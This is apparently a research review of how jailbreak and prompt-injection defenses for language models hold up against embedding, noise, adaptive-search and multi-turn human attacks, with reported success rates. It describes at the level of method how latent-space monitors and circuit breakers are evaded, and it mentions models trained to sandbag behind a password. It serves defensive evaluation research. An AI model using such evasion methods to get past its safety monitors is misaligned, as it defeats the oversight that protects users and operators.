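Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, attacked a detector that reads a prompt's token embeddings and outputs one score. The detector is a small state-space model, which processes tokens one at a time and carries a running summary forward. It sits in front of a language model and blocks prompts that score above zero as harmful, but does not steer the model.

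The attacker could change the embeddings directly, with a total change of length at most 0.5 across the whole prompt. On 20 plain harmful requests, 100 steps of gradient search lowered the average score from 3.681 to 3.675, and no score crossed zero. This result matches the first warning sign almost exactly.

Thapliyal attributes the result to the margin, since a score of about 3.7 is far too high for such a small change to overcome. The arithmetic supports this. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so a 20-token prompt has 15,360, and limiting the change to a total length of 0.5 allows an average change of about 0.004 in each. The search may have worked properly but had almost no room to change the embeddings.

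Two further attacks on the same detector replaced whole tokens, one per step for up to ten steps, on 30 plain harmful requests. The attack that used only the detector's score got past it 93.3% of the time, and the one that also used its gradients succeeded every time. If masking were the problem, using the gradients should have made the attack less successful, so the detector's gradients are probably fine. The detector isn't robust to changes of a realistic size.

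The margin also depends partly on the threshold. At a threshold of zero, the detector flags 55.7% of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine. Thapliyal reports that a threshold of 2.46 cuts this to 1.0% while still catching 99.0% of harmful prompts. An operator would surely prefer the higher threshold, which reduces the average margin from 3.7 to about 1.2.

Neither token attack succeeded on harmful requests inside role-play or similar templates. Thapliyal suggests that longer prompts spread the harmful signal over many positions. If so, ten replacements might be too few, which a longer search would test. The attacks that succeeded on plain requests evaded the detector, but Thapliyal didn't check whether the altered prompts still got harmful answers from a capable model.

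Thapliyal's main interest is a guarantee that doesn't depend on any attack. For a much smaller, purely linear detector of toxic comments, one can compute the exact range of scores that embedding changes up to a given size can produce. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, no change within that limit can flip the result, whatever the gradients look like. A training penalty that stops the running summary from amplifying earlier changes raised the share of comments with this guarantee from 41.0% to 59.2% for changes of up to 0.0001 in each number in the embedding, and from 0.3% to 25.7% for changes of up to 0.001.

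This kind of guarantee rules out masking, but only within its radius. The smaller radius is well below the typical distance between the embeddings of a word and its misspelling, and the proof doesn't cover the jailbreak detector.

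## What do embedding-space and soft-prompt attacks show?

Thapliyal's attacker could change a prompt's embeddings, but only by a tiny amount. Embedding-space attacks usually have no such limit. The attacker feeds the model whatever vectors get an answer, even if they match no word. Researchers also call these vectors a soft prompt. When run properly, these attacks break almost every model, so they can expose inflated claims of robustness but reveal little about which defense is better.

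### Why vectors are easier to search than tokens

GCG needs its trial runs because a token swap is too large a change for a gradient to predict well. An embedding attack can make exactly the small changes that the gradient describes, at every position at once. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, introduced a simple version:

$$e^{(t+1)} = e^{(t)} - \beta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L)$$

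Here $e^{(t)}$ holds the attacked vectors after $t$ rounds, $L$ is the loss on an agreeable opening, and $\beta$ is the step size. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number in the gradient, so tiny gradients don't make a model harder to attack. Without the sign function, the attack still worked but took about ten times as many rounds.

The attack made Llama 2 7B produce the agreeable opening for every request in the test, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. Schwinn and colleagues report that this was several orders of magnitude faster than the token searches of the time. The test counted openings rather than harmful answers, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase after the opening.

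An attacker also controls far more bits with an embedding than with a token. Choosing one token from Gemma 2's vocabulary of about 256,000 takes 18 bits. An embedding in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, which at 16 bits each come to 57,344 bits, about as many as 3,000 tokens. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) reports that one bit of input controls a similar amount of output whether the attacker sets activations or chooses tokens. If so, continuous attacks are stronger mostly because the attacker has more bits to work with.

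### A bound that works in one direction

Every string of $n$ tokens is also a sequence of $n$ embeddings, so an attacker who can choose any vectors can do everything that an attacker limited to tokens can:

$$\min_{e}\ L(e) \;\le\; \min_{t}\ L(E(t))$$

The left side is the lowest loss over all sequences of $n$ vectors. The right side is the lowest loss over all strings of $n$ tokens, where $E$ looks up their embeddings. If no 20 vectors can break a defense, no 20-token suffix can either, but a defense that some 20 vectors break may still hold against every 20-token suffix.

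A failed embedding attack doesn't prove the defense safe either, because the inequality is about the best possible vectors and a search may find much weaker ones. A poor search over vectors can even find a weaker attack than a good search over tokens.

Some changes to embeddings have no equivalent in text. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a prompt's embeddings to make the reply safer. Every adjusted embedding stayed closest to its original token, so the prompt read back as the same text even though the model's behavior changed. If similar small changes can also make a reply harmful, an attacker could not make them by typing a prompt.

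*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* compares attacks that use embeddings with attacks that use real tokens. The team trained monitors to recognize harmfulness in the activations of Llama 3 8B, then searched for suffixes that both jailbroke the model and fooled a monitor. In the embedding attacks, a single suffix of 16 vectors had to work on requests it wasn't optimized for. These suffixes could often cut the share of harmful cases a monitor caught from 100% to 0%, while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. In the token attacks, the team optimized a separate suffix for each request, which is easier, but fooled the monitors only partly. It found no token suffix that worked across requests.

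The gap may overstate how much protection the vocabulary gives, because the embedding search used gradients while the token search used only the model's logits and the monitor's score. A white-box token search might have closed some of the gap.

### Circuit breakers

The best-known test of a latent-space defense against embedding attacks involved a defense applied in training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models so that their activations go off course when they start to produce harmful text. The training used a frozen copy of the original model and two losses:

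$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{orig}},\ h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{ordinary}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{new}}\rVert$$

The first loss pushes the new model's activations on harmful text until they are perpendicular to the original model's, while the second keeps both models' activations the same on ordinary text. Unlike a steering vector, the change is part of the weights. Zou, Phan and colleagues argued that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on which attack produced it, so the defense should work against attacks it never saw in training.

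Their evaluation included GCG and an embedding attack. The figures are ASRs.

| Model | GCG | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary safety training | 88.7% | 92.1% |
| Mistral 7B, adversarial training | 7.8% | 46.3% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 11.2% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary safety training | 44.5% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 2.5% | 9.6% |

Circuit breakers barely lower scores on general benchmarks, and they held an attacker with unlimited choice of vectors to an attack success rate of 9.6%. This looked like a breakthrough, but it was also suspicious, because work on image classifiers had shown that the failure of an unlimited attack can indicate a flawed evaluation.

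### Three changes to the same attack

In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reran the embedding attack on the two released models with three changes, without tuning any settings.

| Version of the attack | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
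| Also checks replies during the search | 100% | 100% |

The original optimizer was very sensitive to its step size and didn't reliably lower the loss. Schwinn and Geisler fixed this by replacing it with the signed update described above.

The original attack started from a row of "x" tokens. The models gave the agreeable opening that the loss rewarded, then kept writing x's, so the loss was low but the replies were useless. Starting from a meaningful sentence instead fixed this.

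Instead of relying on a single reply, Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 replies to each request during the search and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. This corrects the test but also gives the attacker more chances. That is fair in this setting, since anyone who can feed vectors to a model can also read its replies as often as they like. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found a similar effect when prompting Llama 2 repeatedly during the search raised the ASR from 68.5% to 100%.

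The optimizer and the starting text changed together, so the results don't show how much each contributed. The judge model doesn't seem to have inflated the total. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 replies it labeled harmful and found one that was harmless, though other replies to the same request were harmful. Of 20 it labeled harmless, three were harmful.

The new attack shows that circuit breakers didn't remove the inputs that lead to harmful answers. It can't show whether they made those inputs harder to find, because it also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral 7B, none of which had circuit breakers. The original attack, though flawed, did much worse against circuit breakers than against ordinary models, so they probably do make attacks somewhat harder. The intermediate attack reached 51.7% on Llama 3 with circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler might have been able to measure how much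 harder circuit breakers make attacks if they had also run it on the same model without them.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studies models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability in an ordinary locked model, but −11% in one that also had circuit breakers, meaning that performance got worse. The team claims only that circuit breakers resist the fixed edits it tested, and cites Schwinn and Geisler as evidence that attacks optimized for each input do better. The difference makes sense because circuit breakers act each time the model runs, so they undo an edit chosen in advance, while an attacker who optimizes through them can find vectors that still work.

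### What happens when researchers limit the attacker

Researchers can't compare defenses using an attack that always succeeds, so some weaken it on purpose. Easley and Farquhar (2025) did this in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* to test LIRA, another defense applied in training. LIRA trains a model to represent a harmful instruction the same way as a similar instruction that gets a harmless response. It blocks the gradients that come directly from the reply's tokens, so the model mostly changes how it processes a request rather than how it words an answer. A stronger version, AdLIRA, alternates this training with a phase in which the model's early layers learn new representations that still lead to harmful answers.

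Easley and Farquhar limited their embedding attack in two ways. The attacker controls only a share of the numbers in each embedding, from 1/32 up to all of them. At 1/32, the attacker controls 112 of the 3,584 numbers in each Gemma 2 9B embedding, in the same positions for every token. A filter also sets every gradient entry below a small threshold to zero. They call the filter essential because without it, embedding attacks "essentially always succeed against all methods", presumably including their own.

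They also considered limiting how far the vectors can move. But the vectors from successful unrestricted attacks had almost the same length and direction as the originals, so there was little movement to limit. The harmful request already had nearby vectors that would get an answer. This fits the finding in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* that behavior can change a lot while every embedding stays closest to its own token.

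The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the filtered embedding attack, in which the attacker apparently controls all the numbers in the embeddings. It also includes PEZ, a token attack that optimizes vectors but replaces each one with the nearest real token's embedding before running the model. "Gradient difference" is a baseline that trains the model away from unwanted replies.

| Defense | Gemma 2 9B, embedding attack | Gemma 2 9B, PEZ | Llama 3.1 8B, embedding attack |
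|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 95.3% | 57.1% | 93.8% |
| Gradient difference | 93.9% | 44.5% | 57.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 93.7% | 22.2% | 65.6% |
| LIRA | 75.0% | 19.0% | 40.6% |
| AdLIRA | 49.2% | 1.5% | 28.1% |

On Gemma, the two attacks rank the five models in the same order, so the weakened embedding attack gives some information about robustness to text attacks. But it can miss large differences. Circuit breakers cut PEZ's success by more than half, while the embedding attack shows almost no difference between the circuit-breaker model and the released model.

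The limit on the number of positions is a reasonable measure of robustness, because it applies equally to every model and varying it from 1/32 of the positions to all of them gives a curve instead of a single figure. The limit doesn't make the attacker realistic. The attacker still gets 112 numbers for each token in the prompt, and at 16 bits each these hold 1,792 bits, about as much as 100 tokens.

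The filter is much harder to justify. For Gemma 2 9B, the threshold is 0.000002. Easley and Farquhar treat it as a minimum step size and compare it with the gaps between real token embeddings, where even a small gap is about 0.025 in each number. They reason that coarser steps give the attacker fewer bits. However, the filter applies to the gradient, and the size of a gradient entry is not the size of a step. Even if 0.000002 were the minimum step, a gap of 0.025 would hold 12,500 steps, so each number could still carry about 14 bits. Losing so little information shouldn't turn an attack that nearly always succeeds into one that fails half the time.

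A more likely explanation is that many gradient entries fall below the threshold, so the filter deletes the information that guides the search. If so, a defense that merely shrinks a model's gradients would look robust even if it removed none of the harmful inputs. This would be gradient masking, with the evaluator's filter contributing to it, and the signed update avoids this problem. Easley and Farquhar could check by counting the entries the filter deletes for each model. They could also keep the same share of the largest entries for every model, so that overall gradient size no longer matters.

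They describe the embedding attack as an upper bound on what attackers can do, but the limits on the attack invalidate the argument for that bound. Replacing one token with another usually changes nearly all 3,584 numbers in the embedding, but the embedding attack can change only 112. PEZ also adds 60 tokens to the request, while the embedding attack changes only the tokens already there. The embedding attack did beat PEZ in every row of the table, which is useful evidence for the bound but doesn't guarantee it.

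In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran an embedding attack that took about 5 seconds per request on 33 open models, including some with circuit breakers. They compared it with a combination of six text attacks that made 727 attempts per request and took about 1,731 seconds. Models that did badly against one generally did badly against the other. But sending the harmful requests unchanged matched the text attacks' ranking of the models at least as well as the embedding attack did, when the test used 50 or more requests. Across model families, the rank correlation with the text attacks (1 means the same order) was 0.94 for plain requests and between 0.79 and 0.90 for the embedding attack and for prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

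Beyer and colleagues therefore show that a limited embedding attack can rank models, but may not be needed to do so. All the defenses they tested were in the weights, and most of the models were small. Unchanged requests could be a misleading test of a steering defense, because they are the prompts a gate handles best.

### Random noise instead of optimization

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack that uses no optimization or gradients. For each attempt, it adds random noise to the embeddings of a harmful prompt once, before the model starts its answer. If the model refuses, the attack tries again with new noise. It got unsafe replies to all 100 requests in the standard JailbreakBench set on each of six open models, usually in less than a minute per request on one GPU.

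The 100% figure makes the comparison with other attacks look clearer than it is. The table shows four of the six models. The "Noise" column gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded within 20 tries, the same limit as in the other columns.

| Model | Plain requests | Optimized soft prompt | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 93% |
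| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 100% |

On Qwen, the noise attack reached 100% only because Dubey and colleagues tried the last seven requests up to 160 times. Mistral and a sixth model, SmolLM3, answered at least 97% of the requests without an attack.

The optimized soft prompt did worse on Mistral than no attack at all, which suggests that the search was poor. The same type of attack reached 100% on a version of Mistral 7B in Schwinn and Geisler's test. The 81% average that Dubey and colleagues report for soft prompts is therefore weak evidence of what optimized embeddings can do, and it doesn't show that noise is better.

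The definition of success was also generous, since a reply counted as unsafe if it gave any part of what the request asked for, even when it repeated itself in a loop. Some of the requests that succeeded only with noise were fairly mild, such as one for a bot that recommends investments. The team did read every reply labeled unsafe to confirm the label. Noise also produced many nonsensical or irrelevant replies, and each model needed its own noise level, which the team found by testing a small sample of requests.

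The result on Llama 3.1 is still striking. By the team's measure, the noise was about twice as long as the embeddings on that model, and the team finds it remarkable that the request's meaning survives. The meaning probably survives because the noise, like the random shifts to Vicuna-7B's activations, is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction. It moves an embedding toward any given other token by only about 1/32 of the embedding's length, so the original token probably stays the closest.

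*Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) had earlier reported that adding random noise to the activations at every layer weakens refusal. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) reports that adding noise to embeddings as a defense reduces successful jailbreaks.

These results can both be true. The defense combines many noisy copies of a prompt as it generates each token, so unusual copies have little influence, while the attacker can try many noisy copies and needs only one to work. If a model refused 80% of noisy copies independently, a majority vote would almost always refuse, but an attacker with 20 tries would get an answer about 99% of the time.

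### No published test of steering

No published evaluation appears to have run an embedding-space attack, or the noise attack, against a language model with refusal steering switched on. The closest tests each differ from this setup. The attack on *AdaSteer* in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* edits activations at many points inside the model, not just the input. The adaptive attacks on ASTRA and JRS-Rem use continuous inputs, but those inputs are image pixels. Embedding suffixes evaded the monitors in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, which closely resemble harmfulness gates, but those monitors did not trigger a refusal vector.

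Russinovich sets a good example for anyone who tries this with embeddings. When his gradient search failed to exploit CounterSteer's weakness to altered tool calls, he did not report this as white-box robustness. The search rewarded suffixes that made the agent act at once, but in all 306 real cases of this weakness the agent had reasoned first, so the search may have been optimizing for something that never happens in practice. Switching from tokens to embeddings wouldn't fix that, just as a better optimizer alone wouldn't have stopped the circuit-breaker models from writing x's.

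An unlimited embedding attack would probably defeat a fixed refusal vector, since the attacker can adjust thousands of numbers per token to offset it. A more useful test would measure how many rounds, added vectors or controlled dimensions the attacker needs at each steering strength. If steering at a usable strength multiplied these numbers, that would be some evidence that it also hinders text attacks. If they barely changed, low ASRs from token searches would deserve more suspicion. The noise attack would be easy to add, and a defense can't stop it by hiding gradients.

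### Unrealistic threat or sanity check?

Many researchers consider embedding attacks unrealistic for hosted models. Chatbot customers send text and cannot submit vectors. Vectors optimized on one model also work poorly against another, because each model has its own embedding space. Zou, Phan and colleagues call the attack an "unrealistically strong threat model", and Beyer and colleagues call it impractical in the real world. The main exceptions are systems that insert images or retrieved data directly as vectors, a risk that *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* points out.

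Embedding-space attacks are a real threat to open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can feed it any vectors. *Soft Prompt Threats* makes this case and reports that a single soft prompt can work on requests it wasn't optimized for, and that the attack is more efficient than removing safety training by fine-tuning. This matters for circuit breakers and LIRA, which are meant to stay in the weights, but much less for steering, which anyone with the weights can leave out.

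Schwinn and Geisler agree that the attack is unrealistic against proprietary models, but they recommend it as a sanity check. If a defense seems to withstand it, the evaluator should first suspect a flaw in the attack. The circuit-breaker results support this advice, because the original search had ordinary faults that a token search could also have, and they were easier to spot in an attack that should have succeeded easily. Developers of steering defenses can use the same check, but a successful attack would be little evidence that customers could break the defense with text.

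Embedding attacks can occasionally produce results that favor the defender. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, embedding suffixes let a model write SQL without triggering monitors trained to detect it, but the code was wrong more often. If an attacker who can optimize embeddings directly can't avoid this loss of quality, an attacker limited to text probably can't either, unless the embedding search missed a better suffix.

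## How far does an attacker get by sending text alone?

Customers of a hosted chatbot can only write messages, read the replies and try again. Attacks limited to these steps have still had higher success rates than gradient searches against several latent-space defenses.

### Adapting without gradients

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe adaptive attacks as a loop. The attacker proposes some prompts, scores what comes back, selects the best ones and uses them to write a better batch. The paper groups attacks into four families:

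- Gradient attacks, such as GCG, use the model's gradients to choose token swaps.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a language model to write prompts, rewarding it for the ones that score well.
- Search attacks keep a pool of prompts and have a language model rewrite the promising ones.
- Human attackers rely on their own judgment and experience.

Only gradient attacks need the weights. The others need some way to tell a near miss from a complete failure, because a search with only success or failure as feedback amounts to random guessing. The search attack used a second model to rate each attempt from 1 to 10. Against jailbreak defenses, the reinforcement-learning attack combined a harmfulness rating with the defended model's perplexity on a harmful target text, which measures how unlikely the text is under that model, so the attacker needed token probabilities as well as replies.

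An attacker without gradients can still use knowledge of the defense. Nasr and colleagues gave their reinforcement-learning attacker the methods section of each defense's paper. They also tested how much such knowledge helps against MELON, a prompt-injection defense. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if both runs make the same tool call. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search attack given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Given full information, the search soon found text that triggered the malicious call only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

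### Twelve defenses, one of which acts on activations

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Three add instructions to the prompt, three retrain the model, four filter text with a separate classifier, and two look for signs that an input has changed the model's task. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

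Reused attack prompts predicted these results poorly. In the AgentDojo benchmark, an agent uses tools for tasks such as email and travel, and attackers plant instructions in what it reads. On GPT-5 Mini with no added defense, the benchmark's standard attack text never worked, while the search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

Some defenses slowed the attacker down. PIGuard, one of the filters, held the search's success rate to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised the median number of queries before a success from 13 to 46. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The team says it aimed to find out whether each defense can be broken, not how hard that is.

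Human attackers did best overall. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and 29 of its scenarios were also used to test the search attack. At least one person succeeded in each of these scenarios, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This comparison favors the humans because it compares many people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, one beat the search with a 75% success rate, and two did worse.

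Circuit breakers are the only one of the 12 defenses that acts on activations, and they do so through training. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against them on 100% of the HarmBench requests. None of the 12 defenses edits activations while the model runs, so the paper contains no direct evidence about steering.

The circuit-breaker result carries over to steering vectors in one respect, because developers fit both defenses to a fixed set of examples and an attacker can look for text unlike them. *AlphaSteer* showed this weakness against jailbreak families missing from its training data. But the 100% figure gives little idea of how an always-on refusal vector would do, because the vector acts on every prompt, whether or not it resembles the examples. The attacker also had 160 tries per request and a score based on token probabilities, which many services don't return. The paper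 reporting the 100% figure gives no success rate for the same attack on a model without circuit breakers, so it's unclear how much harder they made the attack.

### CounterSteer under text attacks

CounterSteer, a defense that subtracts a fixed vector from everything an agent's tools return, has been tested against several kinds of text-only attacker. Russinovich first measured it on 180 AgentDojo cases with ready-made attacks.

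| Model | Agent compromised, without / with CounterSteer | Ordinary tasks completed, relative to the undefended agent |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.5% / 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.9% / 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.9% / 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.2% / 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% / 5.0% | 100% |

These are good results for a vector that adds almost no computation, though the benign figures need some qualification. The gpt-oss-20b figure was 85.2% before Russinovich corrected for unusual space characters that the benchmark's checker rejects. Steering also interferes with reasoning about the text it covers. When he placed multiple-choice questions from MMLU inside a tool's output, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 70.2%, although accuracy on school math problems didn't change.

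The attacks in the table did not adapt to the defense, and Russinovich ran no adaptive attacks on Gemma or GLM. On gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 30B, CounterSteer reduced the success rate of AutoDojo's repeated rewriting to about a quarter of the undefended rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the rate by less than a fifth, from 37.7% to 30.7%. Another defense cut it to 25.2%, so a larger reduction was possible, although Russinovich considers the undefended rate too low to separate the defenses on this model.

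### Tool hijacking and changed parameters

Russinovich distinguishes two attacker goals. In tool hijacking, the agent calls a tool the attacker chose, for example to send an email the user never asked for. In parameter manipulation, the agent makes the call the user wanted but with a detail the attacker supplied.

He tested both on gpt-oss-20b with the same kind of search. For each of 18 cases, the attacker tried 24 wordings, combining six levels of claimed authority with four voices, and needed only one to work. Tool hijacking succeeded in 3 cases and parameter manipulation in 13. The table compares defenses on parameter manipulation. Spotlighting marks retrieved text with delimiters, CachePrune removes some of the stored internal values the model computed from that text, and SecAlign retrains the model.

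| Defense | Cases broken, out of 18 | Attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 70.8% |
| Spotlighting | 18 | 59.5% |
| CachePrune | 17 | 60.4% |
| CounterSteer | 13 | 30.3% |
| SecAlign | 1 | 0.2% |

CounterSteer did better than the other two run-time defenses, but an attacker with 24 tries still broke most cases. SecAlign did far better, though its training data included the same families of wording that the search used, so the test may overstate its robustness.

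The share of attempts that worked helps to show what a longer search might do. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If each wording succeeded independently with probability $p = 0.303$, the chance that at least one of $k = 24$ wordings would succeed is above 99.9%. CounterSteer nevertheless blocked all 24 wordings in five of the 18 cases, so some cases must be much harder than others. More wordings of the same kind might not succeed in those five cases.

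Tool hijacking, by contrast, worked in only three of the 432 attempts (0.7%), one in each of the three broken cases. The formula predicts about 2.8 broken cases at that rate, so the successes may have been due to chance. If new wordings worked equally often, an attacker with 100 tries per case would break about half of the cases. Russinovich is right that CounterSteer strongly suppresses tool hijacking, but "3 of 18" depends on the attacker stopping after 24 tries per case. He didn't run the same search for tool hijacking on the undefended agent, so the size of the reduction is also unclear.

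He also counted successes more strictly, requiring the attacker's exact text to arrive. By that count, attacks succeeded in one of 18 parameter cases against CounterSteer and three against the undefended agent, which leaves little for a defense to improve on.

### Why mild wording gets through

The strongest wordings for parameter manipulation included the bland corrections, which lack the claims of authority in the examples Russinovich used to build the vector. He took the model's average activations for planted instructions that it followed and subtracted the average for those it resisted. The vector captures whatever separated the two groups, which was partly a commanding tone.

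The margin model used earlier for refusal vectors shows how an attack could avoid such a direction. Suppose the agent follows an instruction when the margin $w^\top h + b$ is positive. Subtracting $\alpha\hat d$ lowers the margin by $\alpha\, w^\top \hat d$. If commands and bland corrections influence the agent through different weights $w$, the same vector affects them by different amounts. In an invented example with $\alpha = 5$, suppose $w^\top\hat d$ is 0.8 for commands and 0.2 for corrections. A command that starts at 3 falls to −1 and fails, while a correction that starts at 2, and so was the weaker attack before steering, falls only to 1 and still works.

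Russinovich found that CounterSteer cut the success of authority-styled attacks by 65–79%, and the success of an instruction with no framing by only 34%.

The most effective tone also differs between models. gpt-oss-20b complied more as the planted text claimed more authority, while Gemma 4 31B and GLM-4.5-Air responded most to firm wording below the top of the scale. On Gemma, text that explicitly claimed to override earlier instructions never changed a parameter in 72 attempts. The most forceful attacks on one model may therefore not be the right examples for fitting a vector on another.

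Wording may not be the whole explanation. Russinovich trained probes on the activations of the planted text to predict whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, and their AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. Probes at the point where the model writes the value reached 0.82–0.90. The model typically quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning before adopting the value, about 1,300 characters into its output. CounterSteer edits only the text that tools return, so it may act before the stage that determines whether the model adopts the value. But the search still broke 11 of 18 cases with steering applied to the model's own output as well, at the highest strength that left the model able to do its tasks.

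He concludes that vectors of this kind are fundamentally limited against parameter manipulation. Results on other models are a little more encouraging. In a held-out test with web pages, CounterSteer cut parameter manipulation from 80.8% to 1.9% on GLM-4.5-Air and from 96.2% to 3.8% on Gemma 4, while 13.5% remained on gpt-oss-20b and 17.3% on Qwen3 30B. Running the 24-wording search on GLM and Gemma would show whether their vectors are better or have only been tested against easier attacks.

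Even 13 of 18 probably underestimates what an attacker could do on gpt-oss-20b. The search drew its wordings from the same grid that Russinovich used to fit the vector, so it mostly stayed within the range the defense was built for. It also did not include text optimized to have a small component along the vector.

### Replaying attacks that people wrote

Russinovich also used attacks from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people planted instructions in emails to an AI assistant. Participants submitted 461,640 attacks against several defenses, including TaskTracker, which uses probes to detect when a model's activations drift away from the user's task. Some of these attacks got past TaskTracker through text alone, and 22 texts beat a combined defense that included it.

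He replayed all 2,018 distinct texts that had fully succeeded in the contest, running them against gpt-oss-20b in 2,052 episodes. They worked 128 times without CounterSteer and never with it. The participants wrote these texts to beat other models and other defenses, so the replay is a defense-unaware attack and not strong evidence that CounterSteer stops human attackers. The undefended model already resisted 94% of the replays. Much of that resistance came from warnings in the contest's prompts, and removing the warnings raised the success rate in a sample of episodes from 7.0% to 25.4%.

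At least 90% of the texts that succeeded on the undefended model faked the structure of a conversation, for example by imitating a user's turn. CounterSteer's vector targets this kind of confusion, and the replay shows that the vector blocks that style very reliably. The replay gives little evidence about what the same people would write if they faced CounterSteer.

### Conversations that stay harmless one turn at a time

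An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers attacked hardened versions of Llama 3 8B through an ordinary chat window, without seeing activations or probabilities. Up to three testers attempted each of 240 HarmBench requests, with 30 minutes each per request. The table compares their attacks with automated attacks on the same requests. DERTA, one of the defenses tested, trains a model to start refusing at any point in its reply.

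| Defense, applied in training | GCG | PAIR | Any of six automated attacks | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.9% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 29.6% | 68.3% | 87.9% |

More than 90% of the successful conversations took more than one turn. A success against circuit breakers took 13.9 minutes on average, which is little time for a determined attacker. Testers reported that the circuit-breaker model's replies turned to gibberish when certain terms came up, and that synonyms often worked. This suggests that the defense responded partly to vocabulary.

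The comparison is imperfect because the automated attacks ran on default settings, while people could vary the model's randomness and try several times. But two people and a language model had to approve each human success, so the human figures are fairly conservative. The team also tested CYGNET, a commercial model with circuit breakers. Its developers had reported no successes for automated text attacks, but people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET was safer than the open circuit-breaker model against automated attacks but less safe against human ones.

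All of these models date from 2024, but later work found the same gap. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) automated Crescendo, an attack in which each message is a mild follow-up to the model's last answer. A language model played the attacker, with up to ten turns per attempt. Against Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, 54.2% of attempts succeeded, slightly fewer than against the ordinary model. Single-turn attacks unseen in training had an average success rate of 3.8%. The team found that the automated judge was sometimes wrong, so the 54.2% is approximate.

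To find out why Crescendo works, the team trained probes to separate the model's activations on harmful replies from those on ordinary ones. The probes were at least 99.7% accurate on single-turn examples. The team then took the final harmful answer from each of five successful conversations and measured the share of its tokens that the probes labeled harmful as they added more of the earlier conversation. In most cases, the share dropped sharply after adding even one earlier exchange and kept falling as they added more. With the whole conversation included, the probes labeled most of the tokens benign, even though the answer hadn't changed.

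Five conversations are a small sample, and the probes may be less reliable than their accuracy suggests, because the team appears to have split individual tokens at random between training and testing. Tokens from the same reply could therefore end up in both sets. But the result makes sense, because a model's activations depend on context and the context here is harmless. The probes gave nearly the same readings when the team pasted the whole conversation into one user message, so the effect doesn't require real turns.

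This matters for both main forms of refusal steering. A gate fitted to single harmful requests could classify each message in such a conversation as ordinary and never fire. An always-on vector doesn't classify messages, but it depends on a gap between harmful and harmless prompts. If the last message looks like any other follow-up question, a vector strong enough to refuse it would probably refuse many innocent follow-ups too. These experiments used circuit breakers, so they don't directly support either prediction, but both are easy to test.

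### When text beats gradients

Researchers have tested circuit breakers against enough kinds of attack for a rough comparison. The requests and judges vary between rows, so only large differences in the results mean much.

| Attack on a model with circuit breakers | What the attacker sees | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (Li, Han and colleagues) | Weights and gradients | 2.9% |
| PAIR (Li, Han and colleagues) | Replies | 5.4% |
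| Human testers (Li, Han and colleagues) | Replies | 51.7% |
| Automated Crescendo (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Replies | 54.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | Replies and token probabilities | 100% |

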